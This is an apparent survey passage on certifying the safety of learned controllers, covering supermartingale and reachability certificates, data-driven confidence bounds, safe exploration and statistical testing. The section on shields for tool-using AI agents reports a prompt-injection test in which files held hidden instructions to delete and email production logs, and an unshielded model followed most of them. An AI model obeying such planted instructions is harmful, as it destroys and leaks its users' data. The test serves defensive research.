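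To cover the states in between, the verifier uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If a function has a Lipschitz constant of 3, moving its input by 0.01 changes its output by at most 0.03. Suppose every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. At each grid point, the verifier requires the expected value of B to fall by more than

τ × K, where K = L_B × (L_f × (L_π + 1) + 1),

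and L_B, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the environment and the controller. Moving the state by τ changes the action by at most L_π × τ, and the next state by at most L_f × (L_π + 1) × τ. The formula adds the resulting change in B at the next state to the change in B at the current one. If the condition holds at every grid point, the expected value of B therefore falls at every state.

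For B(x) = x/10 in the example above, L_B = 0.1 and L_f = 1.4, and there is no controller, so K = 0.24. The expected value of B falls by 0.005x at each step. With τ = 0.001, the check succeeds for x above 0.048, and about 5,000 grid points cover the range from there to 10. A grid over two such variables with the same spacing would need about 25 million points.

The check fails close to x = 0 however fine the grid is, because the fall in B shrinks with x. One solution is to treat the smallest states as a goal region and prove only that the run reaches that region before failing. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) describes a similar problem for other certificates near an equilibrium, a state where the system stays at rest. Both sides of the inequality are zero there, and solvers can report points arbitrarily close to the equilibrium as potential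 counterexamples. The paper solves this by comparing the error with a simple quadratic function.

The loop is not guaranteed to succeed. Chatterjee and colleagues note that a new round of training can produce a worse candidate than the last.

Reinforcement learning may already produce good candidate certificates, because many algorithms train a value function, which estimates the future reward from each state. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that a suitable reward turns the exact value function into a certificate. For example, suppose the reward is 1 for each step in the goal and 0 elsewhere, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. A run that reaches the goal after n steps and stays there has a value of 10 × 0.9ⁿ. Subtracting this from 10 gives a function that falls at every step until it reaches 0 at the goal. The theorem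 covers only properties that the controller satisfies with probability 1, so it can't yet certify a risk limit such as 0.05, and the experiments used a small grid world.

### Training on proven bounds

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) combines the learner and the verifier. The method divides the state space into cells and computes proven bounds on the certificate in each one. The training loss is the sum of the worst violations these bounds allow. If it reaches zero, the certificate's conditions hold at every state and no separate check is needed. During training, the method splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin.

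The systems are stochastic differential equations, in which noise acts continuously rather than in steps. The condition on the expected value becomes a condition on its rate of change. With one state variable, a drift f and a noise strength g, it is

f(x) × B′(x) + ½ × g(x)² × B″(x) < 0.

The second derivative B″ rules out ReLU networks, whose graphs have kinks, so the certificate needs a smooth activation function.

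All the certificates in the table prove that, with a probability of at least 0.95, the system reaches its goal without failing, so the failure probability is at most 0.05. Kong and colleagues compare their method with one that Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina published in 2025, which trains on samples and then verifies. The first system is a pendulum with a trained controller. The others are geometric Brownian motions, which are random processes whose noise grows with the state.

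| System | State variables | Cells, 2025 method | Cells, new method | Time, 2025 method | Time, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 49,306 | 9,227 | 129 s | 423 s |
| Brownian motion | 2 | 92,911 | 607 | 54 s | 14 s |
| Brownian motion | 3 | out of memory | 7,319 | – | 11 min |
| Brownian motion | 4 | not run | 61,228 | – | 71 min |
| Brownian motion | 5 | not run | 342,208 | – | 32 h |

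The new method needs far fewer cells, but the computing time still rises steeply with the number of variables. Kong and colleagues also trained controllers and certificates together for four systems. The most realistic was a model of the XV-15, a NASA tilt-rotor aircraft, which had to move from near-hover to forward flight. The model has three state variables, and the computation took 23 hours. All the simulated runs of the four controllers succeeded, so the true failure probabilities may be well below the certified limit of 0.05.

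### The variant that checks only samples

For larger systems, Kong and colleagues offer a variant without cells. It first trains the network in the ordinary way, then fixes every layer except the last and chooses the last layer's weights so that the conditions hold at many random states. Choosing these weights is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly even with a million samples.

The guarantee comes from the scenario approach, a statistical method that a later section covers. If N is the number of samples and d the number of weights in the last layer, then with confidence 1 − δ the conditions hold everywhere except on a fraction ε of the states, as long as

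N ≥ 2 × (ln(1/δ) + d) / ε.

The number of state variables doesn't appear in this formula. With a million samples, the method handled a Brownian motion with ten variables in 94 seconds. The violating fraction was at most 0.013%, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹.

For this system the certificate gives a failure probability of about 0.000006, but this isn't a proven bound because, as Kong and colleagues point out, it holds only if the conditions are also true on the unchecked fraction of the space. Ville's inequality applies only if the expected value of B doesn't rise at any state a run can visit. A narrow strip that every run crosses could take up less than 0.013% of the space, and if the controller always fails there, its failure probability is 1.

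The experiments show that ordinary training isn't enough. When Kong and colleagues left the last layer unchanged, at least one sample violated the conditions in every case.

### Hamilton–Jacobi values and error margins

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability assumes the worst disturbance instead of a random one. Let M(s) be the smallest distance between a run from s and the failure set within a time T, under the best control and the worst disturbance. Distances inside the failure set count as negative. If M(s) is positive, the best controller avoids failure up to time T under any disturbance.

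M is a distance, not a probability, and it usually describes the best possible controller rather than a given trained one. Engineers therefore often use it in a safety filter, which overrides the trained controller when M gets too low.

M is the solution of a partial differential equation. The computation needed to solve it on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. DeepReach, a method from 2021, instead trains a neural network M̂ to satisfy the equation at random points. The residual is the amount by which M̂ fails to satisfy the equation at a point. Because the residual is almost never exactly zero, M̂ can be positive at unsafe states.

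An error margin deals with this. If M̂ differs from M by at most e at every state, there are three cases:

- **M̂(s) > e.** The state is safe. These states form an inner, or pessimistic, safe set.
- **M̂(s) ≤ −e.** The state is unsafe. All the others form an outer, or optimistic, safe set, which includes every safe state.
- **M̂(s) between −e and e.** The state is undecided.

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues derive such a margin from the residual in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025). If M̂ is off by at most ε₁ at the end of the horizon, and the residual is at most ε₂ everywhere, then e = ε₁ + ε₂ × T, because the error can grow by at most ε₂ per unit of time. A satisfiability solver checks both bounds, and any counterexample it finds guides further training.

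The case study is a small system with two variables, position and velocity, and a network with only 16 hidden neurons. The solver proved a margin of 0.3 in 23 minutes and, after more training, 0.243 in 92 minutes. It found a counterexample to 0.2187, and further training could not get below that level. Even the best margin is coarse compared with the function that defines the starting set, which has a value of −0.5 at the centre.

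*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) trains the network with a loss that pushes the residual below zero by a chosen amount, so that M̂ tends to lie below M and errors tend to be on the safe side. A second term keeps the network from classifying every state as unsafe, as it did when trained without this term and the safety margin. In a collision-avoidance problem with six variables, ConDR classified 0.06% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 1.2% for DeepReach.

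ConDR's theorem also turns a limit on the residual into an error margin, but the limit has to hold everywhere. Givens and colleagues estimate it from 200,000 samples, which gives a limit that holds for 99% of states with 0.999 confidence. This works for systems with up to 13 variables, but it doesn't rule out failures. In the six-variable problem, they used the network as a safety filter and started from states they knew were safe. Against a trained adversary, 7.8% of runs still collided, compared with 9.8% for DeepReach and 16% without a filter.

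Some "certified" guarantees are probabilistic and don't prove the result for every state. In *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026), a state in the certified set really belongs there with probability at least 1 − ε. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) similarly uses samples to bound the proportion of unsafe states in a learned safe set.

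### When the search finds no certificate

A failed search does not show that the controller is unsafe. In experiments by Clement and colleagues on a model racing car with four state variables, the older training method ran for 150 minutes without producing a verified set. Their own method found one in 29 minutes for the same type of network, so the controller was safe on that set even though the older method did not verify it.

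The older method uses the network's slope to look for violations near individual points, so it can miss violations elsewhere, which the slower exact solver then has to find. The new method first maps whole regions where the conditions fail, then trains on states from all of them. Its regions are boxes, which fit curved boundaries poorly. This may be why it did no better than the older method on the cart-pole, although it was about four times as fast.

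A search can fail for other reasons. The network may be too small to represent a valid certificate, as with the multiples of x in the earlier example. The true failure probability is always a valid certificate, but it can jump between neighboring states, which a continuous function can't reproduce. A valid candidate may also fail the grid check because the grid is too coarse.

A counterexample from the verifier applies only to the candidate, so it isn't evidence that the controller is dangerous either. In the multiplication example, the candidate (x/10)² violates the third condition at every x, because its expected value rises by 10.5% at each step. But the failure probability from x = 1 is at most 0.035.

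### Certificates for lower bounds

To show that a controller is unsafe, one needs a function that bounds the failure probability from below. Such a function L has three properties:

- L(s) lies between 0 and 1 for every state s.
- From any state s outside the failure set, the expected value of L at the next state is at least L(s).
- Along runs that never fail, L tends to 0.

The proof reverses the earlier one. If L is held fixed once a run fails, its expected value never falls below L(s). L is at most 1 on failed runs and shrinks to 0 on all others, so the failure probability is at least L(s).

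Without the third property, L = 1 everywhere would "prove" that every system is certain to fail. The property also makes lower bounds harder to obtain, because one has to know what happens to the runs that don't fail.

In the multiplication example, the step that causes failure starts below 10 and therefore lands below 14. This suggests L(x) = (x/14)^1.47, which is at most 1 at every state a run can reach up to and including failure. With this exponent, the expected value of L rises by 0.04% at each step. In runs that never fail, x shrinks towards 0, because one step of each kind multiplies it by 0.7. L therefore has all three properties, and L(1) = 0.021, so the failure probability from x = 1 is between 0.021 and 0.035. These bounds certify the start as safe for a limit of 0.05 and would show it to be unsafe for a limit of 0.02.

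With a fixed time horizon, the third property only requires L to be at most 0 at the end of any run that hasn't failed. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations* (Gim, Yang and Kim, 2026) uses this to certify both a lower and an upper function for systems with random noise and a disturbance chosen to steer the state into a target. The functions bound the probability that the state is in the target at time T, rather than at any time up to T.

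Each bound widens by the proven limit on the residual multiplied by the remaining time, as in the method of Solanki and colleagues. Because runs can leave the region covered by the proof, the upper function must be at least 1 and the lower function at most 0 at the region's edge. The bounds then hold whatever happens outside.

Gim and colleagues completed such a proof for a system with one state variable, where the target runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and T is 1. From states within 0.546 of zero, the disturbance can force the system into the target with probability at least 0.5. From states between 1.332 and 2.258 away from zero, it can't reach that probability. The proof leaves the states between these two ranges undecided. It also leaves those beyond 2.258 undecided, because the upper function has to rise to 1 at the edge of the region. Even with one variable, the two functions needed 202,081 and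 239,406 cells.

They also trained networks for systems with three, four and ten variables, but didn't certify them. In the three-variable problem, which models two aircraft, they picked 1,000 states where the network's estimate was between 0.4 and 0.5. Simulated runs from these states ended in the target 30% of the time on average, and 15% of the time when the noise was half as strong. The gap between the estimates and these results isn't necessarily the network's error, because they simulated only one learned pair of strategies and counted hits on the exact target instead of a smoothed version.

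## Bounds when the environment is known only from data

The methods so far mostly assume that the analyst knows the environment's probabilities, such as the 0.2 chance that an action sticks. In practice these numbers are often estimated from logged runs, so the bounds have to allow for estimation error as well as for differences between the states in a region.

### From counts to a set of plausible models

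To isolate estimation error, suppose that regions A and B in the robot example contain one state each. Each move then has a single, unknown probability. In the logs, the robot left A 1,000 times and entered the corridor 200 of those times. The logs also contain 1,000 trips through the corridor, including runs that began there, and 100 ended in a collision. Multiplying the two frequencies gives an estimated failure probability of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, but the true value could be higher.

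Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a frequency is likely to be from the true probability. With N independent trials, the chance that they differ by η or more is at most 2 × exp(−2Nη²). Setting this equal to an error probability e and solving for η gives

η = √(ln(2/e) / (2N)).

Both intervals have to be correct for the final bound to hold. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their error probabilities, so a total error of 0.05 allows each interval an error probability of 0.025. With N = 1,000, η is 0.047. The probability of entering the corridor is then between 0.153 and 0.247, and the probability of colliding there is between 0.053 and 0.147.

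Every pair of values in these intervals is a plausible model of the environment. The pessimistic bound is the highest failure probability in any of these models, 0.247 × 0.147 = 0.036, which is below the safety limit of 0.05. The optimistic bound is the lowest, 0.153 × 0.053 = 0.008. With the same frequencies but only 100 trials of each kind, the pessimistic bound would be 0.086, which is above the limit, and the verdict would be "undecided".

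Larger models need more intervals, but dividing the error among them increases η only slowly because η depends on the logarithm of e. With 200 unknown probabilities instead of two, η rises from 0.047 to 0.067.

For rare events, the Clopper–Pearson interval is much tighter. It uses the exact binomial distribution and includes every probability under which the observed count would not be too unlikely. Suppose none of the 1,000 trips through the corridor ended in a collision. With the same error of 0.025, split evenly between the two ends of the interval, the upper limit is 0.0044, because at that collision probability, 1,000 trips would produce no collisions only 1.25% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.047.

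### What the confidence level covers

A guarantee of this kind involves two probabilities. With confidence 1 − δ over the data, the failure probability from every covered state is at most p. In the example, δ is 0.05 and p is 0.036.

p is a probability over runs of the robot, and δ is a probability over the logs. Suppose that δ is 0.05 and 100 warehouses each compute a bound from their own logs. On average, at most five of them get a false bound, and in those warehouses the robot could fail on every run. In each of the others, the robot's failure probability is at most the bound for that warehouse. More runs don't correct a false bound, because every run in a warehouse takes place in the same environment.

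The analyst can choose the confidence level, but with the same logs, a higher level gives a higher pessimistic bound. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9%, for example, raises the bound from 0.036 to 0.043.

### Certificates for tool-using AI agents

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) computes such bounds for AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task by calling tools, for example to read or delete a file. Failure means an irreversible harmful action, such as deleting a database.

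An agent's full state is its whole transcript, which is too large to analyse, so Baheri and Wei replace it with a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files. They place a filter, called a shield, between the agent and its tools. The shield lists the permitted types of tool call in each state and always allows the agent to halt and hand over to a human.

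The pessimistic recursion takes the worst permitted action at every step, so the bound holds for any controller that uses the shield. An operator can replace the language model without computing a new bound, as long as the environment, the tools and the definition of harm stay the same.

The unknown quantities are the outcome probabilities for each pair of a state and an action. For a pair with n observations and k possible outcomes, the method considers every distribution whose differences from the observed frequencies add up to at most

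β = √((2/n) × ln((2ᵏ − 2) × R / δ)),

where R is the number of pairs with more than one possible outcome. With two outcomes, this is the same as Hoeffding's interval. To find the worst distribution, the method moves a probability of up to β/2 from the safest outcomes to the most dangerous one. For example, suppose three outcomes have frequencies of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, and pessimistic values of 0, 0.5 and 1. The estimated risk is 0.06. If β is 0.1, the worst distribution is 0.85, 0.08 and 0.07, with a risk of 0.11.

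Agents choose their own actions, so the number of observations can depend on earlier results. For instance, an agent might stop using a tool after its first error. A formula for a fixed sample size then does not apply. Baheri and Wei therefore fix n for each pair before they look at the logs, and use exactly the first n observations. If a pair has fewer, they allow any of its possible outcomes to have probability 1. The user has to list all of these possible outcomes, because a missing one can make the bound false.

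### Testing the certificates

The first test is a 7 × 7 grid where the true probabilities are available for comparison. The agent starts in one corner and must reach the opposite corner within 16 steps without entering the 3 × 3 block in the middle. Each move slips with probability 0.16. Without a shield, the worst controller is almost certain to enter the block.

From 12,000 logged episodes, the method built a shield with a pessimistic bound of 0.072, within the safety limit of 0.10. The exact risk with the worst controller the shield permitted was 0.009. Recomputing the bound for the same shield gave 0.189 with 3,000 episodes and 0.023 with 120,000, so the gap between the bound and the exact risk shrank from 0.180 to 0.014.

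Baheri and Wei also drew 100 independent datasets at each of two sizes and built a shield from each one. The bound held for every dataset.

| Episodes per dataset | True bounds | Average pessimistic bound | Average exact risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 100 of 100 | 0.076 | 0.002 |
| 12,000 | 100 of 100 | 0.074 | 0.008 |

If the real confidence level were exactly 95%, the chance that all 100 bounds would be true would be only 0.6%, so the method is more cautious here than it has to be. The exact risk rises with more data because the shield can then permit more actions. Fixing n in advance also makes the shield stricter. In the 12,000-episode test, the shield forbade 50.5% of the state–action pairs, compared with 25.5% if the method could have used every observation.

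The second test is a simulated file system where the agent must get confirmation before changing a file in a protected directory. It causes harm if it gives itself access too early and then writes or deletes, or if it deletes files elsewhere and then sends a message. The logs come from 4,000 episodes of a careful scripted agent that never did either. The table compares shields built from these logs.

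| Shield | Pessimistic bound | Risk with an adversarial controller | State–action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats observed frequencies as exact | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Uses confidence sets | 0 | 0 | 4.2% |
| Uses 95% Bayesian intervals | 0 | 0 | 8.3% |
| Forbids pairs with fewer than 10 observations | none | 0 | 80.2% |

Treating the frequencies as exact assigns zero probability to any harm absent from the logs. The confidence sets give a correct bound because they include the possibility that an untried action is dangerous.

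Baheri and Wei then put small open-weight language models behind the shield without refitting it. In 39 of each controller's 150 episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. When the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, ran without the shield and always chose its most likely action, 31 of these attacks succeeded. With the shield, none of the seven controllers caused harm in a total of 1,050 episodes, and the 7-billion-parameter model still completed 55.3% of its tasks. The shield raised a 3-billion-parameter model's completion rate from 3.3% to 38.7%, because the model went back for confirmation after its premature attempts to gain access were blocked.

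### The Markov assumption

These bounds assume that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current yes-or-no facts and the chosen action (the Markov assumption). If the facts leave out something important, the frequency computed from the logs combines situations with different risks and may be wrong for all of them.

Baheri and Wei tested this assumption by checking whether the outcomes of a state–action pair also depended on the previous state. They found no such dependence in the 160 pairs they could test on the grid or the 15 in the file system. When they deliberately removed the fact recording confirmation, the test detected dependence in 4 of 7 pairs. Passing the test doesn't prove the assumption, because it can't detect dependence on earlier states or check pairs that rarely occur in the logs.

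The analyst can also allow for a limited violation. If the history can change each outcome distribution by a total of η, adding T × η / 2 to the bound covers the effect over T steps. Even an η of 0.01 adds 0.08 over 16 steps, which more than doubles the original bound of 0.072.

### Sampling from regions of different states

The same problem arises when regions contain a continuum of states. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 trips through the corridor end in a collision. The collision probability could be 0.1 everywhere in the corridor, or the robot could always collide from a tenth of the entry points and never from the rest. The count estimates an average over the states the robot visited, but an IMDP needs limits that hold at every state.

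*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of extra knowledge that earlier researchers have used to get bounds from data. One is a known linear rule for how the system moves, with only the noise unknown. The analyst can then apply each logged noise value to every state in a region and see where the system would go next. The other is a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how differently two nearby states can behave.

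Bahmani and colleagues call an IMDP stable if every interval either has a lower limit above 0 or is exactly 0. Over unlimited time, it matters whether the lower limit is 0 or just above it. Suppose a robot faces the same kind of danger at every step. If its failure probability per step lies in [0.0001, 0.2], it will eventually fail, so the optimistic bound is 1. If the interval is [0, 0.2], the optimistic bound is 0.

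Stability requires every observed transition to have a positive probability and every unobserved transition to have an upper limit of exactly 0. Finite data can't establish the second condition without outside knowledge of which transitions are impossible. Bahmani and colleagues argue that models from reinforcement learning are naturally stable because every observed transition gets a positive probability, but this addresses only the first condition.

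Their algorithms handled drone models with up to 14.9 million transitions and spacecraft models with up to 6 million. Splitting a total error probability of 0.05 evenly among 14.9 million Hoeffding intervals, with 1,000 samples each, gives a margin of 0.10, about twice the margin for two intervals. But that margin is far too wide to be useful if an action has 100 possible successors, because their average probability is only 0.01.

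### Models from logs without confidence sets

Some methods build a model from logged runs and check it without allowing for estimation error. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) groups logged states into clusters and uses the observed frequencies as transition probabilities. The model checker Storm then searches the resulting graph for violations of a safety requirement.

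Le and colleagues treat a violation as conclusive evidence that the controller is unsafe, but conclude nothing if Storm finds none, because the logs may lack the dangerous runs. But a violation also needs checking in the real environment, because clustering can join pieces of different runs into a path that no single run can follow, as happens with the spurious counterexamples in the section on refinement.

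The result also depends on the clustering. With the paper's own clustering method, Storm found between 5 and 11 violations in each of three tasks. With k-means, a standard clustering method, it found two violations in one task and none in the other two, for the same controllers.

If Storm finds no violations, the method switches to falsification, a targeted search for failures. The search starts from states with a high estimated risk and changes them to reach situations that are rare in the logs. Le and colleagues tested this on controllers with a shield that switches to a safer controller when the estimated risk is high. Storm found no violations in either of two tasks, but falsification reported 63 in the maze task and 57 in the navigation task.

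These counts may include false alarms because the search reports a violation whenever a learned risk estimate exceeds a threshold, even if no collision has occurred, and because some of the altered states may be unreachable. The paper also proves a limit on the chance of missing a violation, but the proof assumes that the graph either contains every unsafe run or marks its starting region as risky.

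### Bounds from Bayesian neural network models

Another approach is to train a neural network to predict the environment's next state. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set of weights. This distribution, called the posterior, describes which models are plausible given the data.

*Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2024) bounds the probability that a controller reaches a goal in time without entering an unsafe state. Subtracting the lower bound from 1 gives a pessimistic bound on the probability of failure, where failure includes arriving too late.

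The method divides the state space into regions and works backwards from the goal. For each region, it samples sets of weights and puts a small box around each. It then uses interval propagation to check whether every state in the region leads to regions with a success probability of at least v, for every set of weights in the box and all but the most extreme noise. The method adds up the posterior probability of the boxes that pass and multiplies the total by v and by the probability that the noise stays within its limits. If the boxes hold 0.9 of the posterior, v is 0.95 and the noise factor is 0.96, the success probability is at least 0.82, so the failure probability is at most 0.18.

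Wicker and colleagues tested this on an object that has four state variables and moves around obstacles. They compared an ordinary trained controller with one optimised for the bound. The table gives their results as failure probabilities.

| Obstacle layout | Controller | Simulated failure rate | Average pessimistic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | ordinary | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| One obstacle | optimised | 0.06 | 0.21 |
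| Three obstacles | ordinary | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Three obstacles | optimised | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Zigzag | ordinary | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Zigzag | optimised | 0.00 | 0.29 |

The last column is an average over all regions, including those where the bound is 1, so it doesn't measure how loose the bound is for the simulated runs. Verifying a horizon of 50 steps took about six hours on 90 processor cores.

These guarantees have no separate confidence level because the failure probability already includes uncertainty about the environment, and the bound is only as reliable as the posterior. For the ordinary controller in the one-obstacle layout, the average pessimistic bound was 0.79 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower way of computing the posterior, and 0.60 with variational inference, a faster approximation. Variational inference tends to underestimate uncertainty, as Wicker and colleagues point out,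 so its smaller bound isn't evidence of a safer controller.

The method also draws new weights at every step, although the real environment doesn't change between steps. Suppose a robot crashes after two skids in a row, and the posterior gives equal probability to a floor where it always skids and one where it never does. The robot's probability of crashing in its first two steps is then 0.5, but drawing new weights at each step gives 0.25.

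### Pessimistic and optimistic safe sets

Collecting data can be dangerous if the controller has to try unfamiliar states. In research on safe exploration, the pessimistic safe set contains the states that can already be certified as safe from the data, and the optimistic safe set contains those that may still turn out to be safe.

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) study a rover that knows exactly where each action leads, but not which states are safe. It starts in a small set of safe states and takes noisy measurements of a safety value, such as the slope of the ground.

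Suppose the rover can handle slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the slope changes by at most 4 degrees per metre. At one spot, the confidence interval for the slope is 18 to 22 degrees. Every place within 2 metres must then be safe, because 22 + 2 × 4 = 30. If the true slope is 18 degrees, we could certify places up to 3 metres away with a more precise measurement.

A safe place isn't enough if the rover has to cross a cliff to get there, or can't get out again. The rover may therefore enter a new state only if it meets three conditions:

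- **Safety.** The measurements and the limit on how fast the slope changes certify the state.
- **Reachability.** The rover can get there in one step from the current pessimistic set.
- **Returnability.** From there, the rover can get back to that set through certified states.

Returnability excludes a flat-bottomed crater if its only exit is too steep. It also guarantees that the rover always has a safe next move.

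The algorithm repeatedly looks at the states in the pessimistic set where a good measurement could certify more states as safe. It picks the one with the widest confidence interval, sends the rover there along a safe path and measures again. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the rover never enters an unsafe state and eventually certifies every state it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. Since the rover's moves aren't random, the guarantee has a confidence level but no separate failure probability.

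Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use both sets to decide when to stop exploring. Their algorithm gives uncertified states in the optimistic set the highest plausible reward and certified states the lowest. If the best plan under these rewards stays inside the pessimistic set, more exploration can't improve the reward much, so the rover turns to its main task.

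Wachi and Sui describe states outside the optimistic set as unsafe with high probability, but their formula can also exclude safe ones. Suppose the rover measures a slope of exactly 30 degrees at the edge of the set. The formula allows for 34 degrees one metre further on, so it may never add that place, even if the slope there is only 25 degrees. A place outside the set may therefore be safe but impossible to certify with this method.

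### What the smoothness assumptions carry

These methods rely on smoothness assumptions for all knowledge about unvisited states. Turchetta and colleagues assume a Lipschitz constant, as do Wachi and Sui. Both groups also model the safety value with a Gaussian process, which predicts values at unvisited states from nearby measurements and gives a margin of error for each prediction. The margin is valid only if the true function is smooth enough for the chosen model.

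Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, estimate the safety value at a state by averaging the measurements within a distance λ, instead of using a Gaussian process. They still use the Lipschitz constant, L. The margin of error is L × λ plus a noise term, and more data shrinks only the noise term. With the settings for their artificial grid, the margin is 0.14 with 10 nearby measurements, 0.10 with 100, and never less than 0.08. But the time for each update stays constant, whereas with a Gaussian process it grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

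On a map of real Martian terrain, Murali and colleagues' method explored in 0.79 seconds without entering an unsafe state, while Wachi and Sui's took 10.73 seconds and entered one. Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified safe states for their method and 674 for Wachi and Sui's. But the 40 × 40 map has only 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 can't be a count of distinct safe cells. They also reused the Lipschitz constant from the artificial grid for the Martian terrain. If the real slope changes faster than this constant allows, the guarantee doesn't apply, even though this run had no violations.

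The assumption can fail at a cliff. In the slope example, the rover would certify everything within 2 metres as safe, including the edge of a cliff 1 metre away. In *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations*, Wachi, Wei and Sui (2021) note that safety changes just as abruptly in traffic, where it depends on whether another car or a pedestrian is present. Their method doesn't need safety to vary smoothly from place to place, because the robot uses its sensors to observe features of nearby states before entering them.

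That method instead assumes that safety is a known increasing function of a weighted sum of the features. In simulated tests, Wachi and colleagues report rewards comparable to those of several standard methods, with no unsafe actions. But if the features leave out something that matters, such as ice under fresh snow, the robot can certify a dangerous state as safe.

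## How guarantees over all states compare with statistical testing

The methods for unknown environments need extra knowledge, such as a limit on how fast a slope can change, to certify states that nobody has visited. Plain testing doesn't need this, because it only bounds the average failure probability over the starting states that the tester samples. It gives strong results for that average with little computation.

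### What 3,000 clean rollouts prove

Suppose a tester draws each start independently from some distribution, and n rollouts produce no failures. If the average failure probability is p, one rollout is clean with probability 1 − p, and all n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

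For 3,000 clean rollouts, p is 0.000998, or about 0.001. The formula doesn't depend on the number of state variables or the size of the network, because each rollout counts only as a failure or a success.

Now suppose the controller always fails from 0.01% of starts and never from the others. The chance that 3,000 rollouts miss all of the failing starts is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.74. The tester then reports an upper bound of 0.001, which is correct because the true average is 0.0001, but V is 1 at every failing start. The tester would need about 30,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of sampling at least one failing start.

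The number of rollouts grows in inverse proportion to the limit. The last column assumes a simulator that completes 40 runs per second.

| Limit on the average failure probability | Clean rollouts needed for 95% confidence | Simulation time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 1.5 seconds |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 75 seconds |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 12 minutes |
| 0.000001 | 3 million | 21 hours |
| 0.00000001 | 300 million | 87 days |

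On a real road, the last row requires far more testing. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) gives the example of a company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million good miles. The car must then crash less than once per 100 million miles, and showing this with 95% confidence takes 300 million miles without a crash. If one crash occurs during the test, the test must cover about 474 million miles.

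The 5% error applies to a single test of a single controller. A controller with an average failure probability of 0.001 passes the 3,000-rollout test 5% of the time. If a team tests 20 such controllers, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking applies this kind of test to a formal model of the system. A program simulates random runs, checks each one against the safety requirement, and returns a confidence interval for the failure probability. It needs to store only the current run, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of states, whereas the exact method of Gross and Spieker has to list every reachable state.

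In deep statistical model checking, the trained network chooses the actions and a model generates the outcomes. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), this works without access to the network's weights but still requires a formal model that a computer can run.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, found that many tools produce wrong intervals more often than their stated confidence allows. A common cause is the textbook Wald interval, which relies on a normal approximation. After 3,000 clean runs, the estimated spread is zero, so both ends of the interval are 0. This happens 74% of the time in the pocket example, and the interval is then wrong because the true average is 0.0001. An interval with a stated confidence of 95% would therefore be right at most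 26% of the time. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval. For a clean test, the formula above gives its upper limit if all the allowed error is assigned to the upper side.

Stopping a test as soon as the interval is narrow enough is also unsound, even with Clopper–Pearson intervals. The width depends on the results so far, so the rule tends to stop the test when those results are misleading. A tester can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance, or by assigning part of the allowed error to a rough first estimate and using that estimate to choose the number of runs for a second stage.

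Statistical testing is harder over an unlimited horizon, because a run that hasn't failed after 1,000 steps may still fail later. The program has to detect when a run can no longer fail. In general, that means storing the states the run has visited, so testing loses its memory advantage.

### Bounds on the next run

Conformal prediction bounds how badly the next run will go. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) use it in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* for a simulated car that steers around obstacles to a target. A run scores 0 if the car stays inside a series of safe boxes and reaches the target. Otherwise, the score is the total distance by which the car misses them.

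In each of three test cases, all 1,000 simulated runs scored 0. If a new run comes from the same distribution, each of the 1,001 runs is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the new run is worse than all the others is at most 1/1,001, or just under 0.001.

Xu and colleagues describe this as certifying any future run with 99.9% confidence. However, the 0.001 failure probability is an average over possible sets of test runs as well as over the next run, so a controller that has passed can still have a failure probability above 0.001. For example, a controller that fails with probability 0.003 has a 5% chance of passing 1,000 runs. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 0.003 with 95% confidence, or 0.007 with 99.9% confidence.

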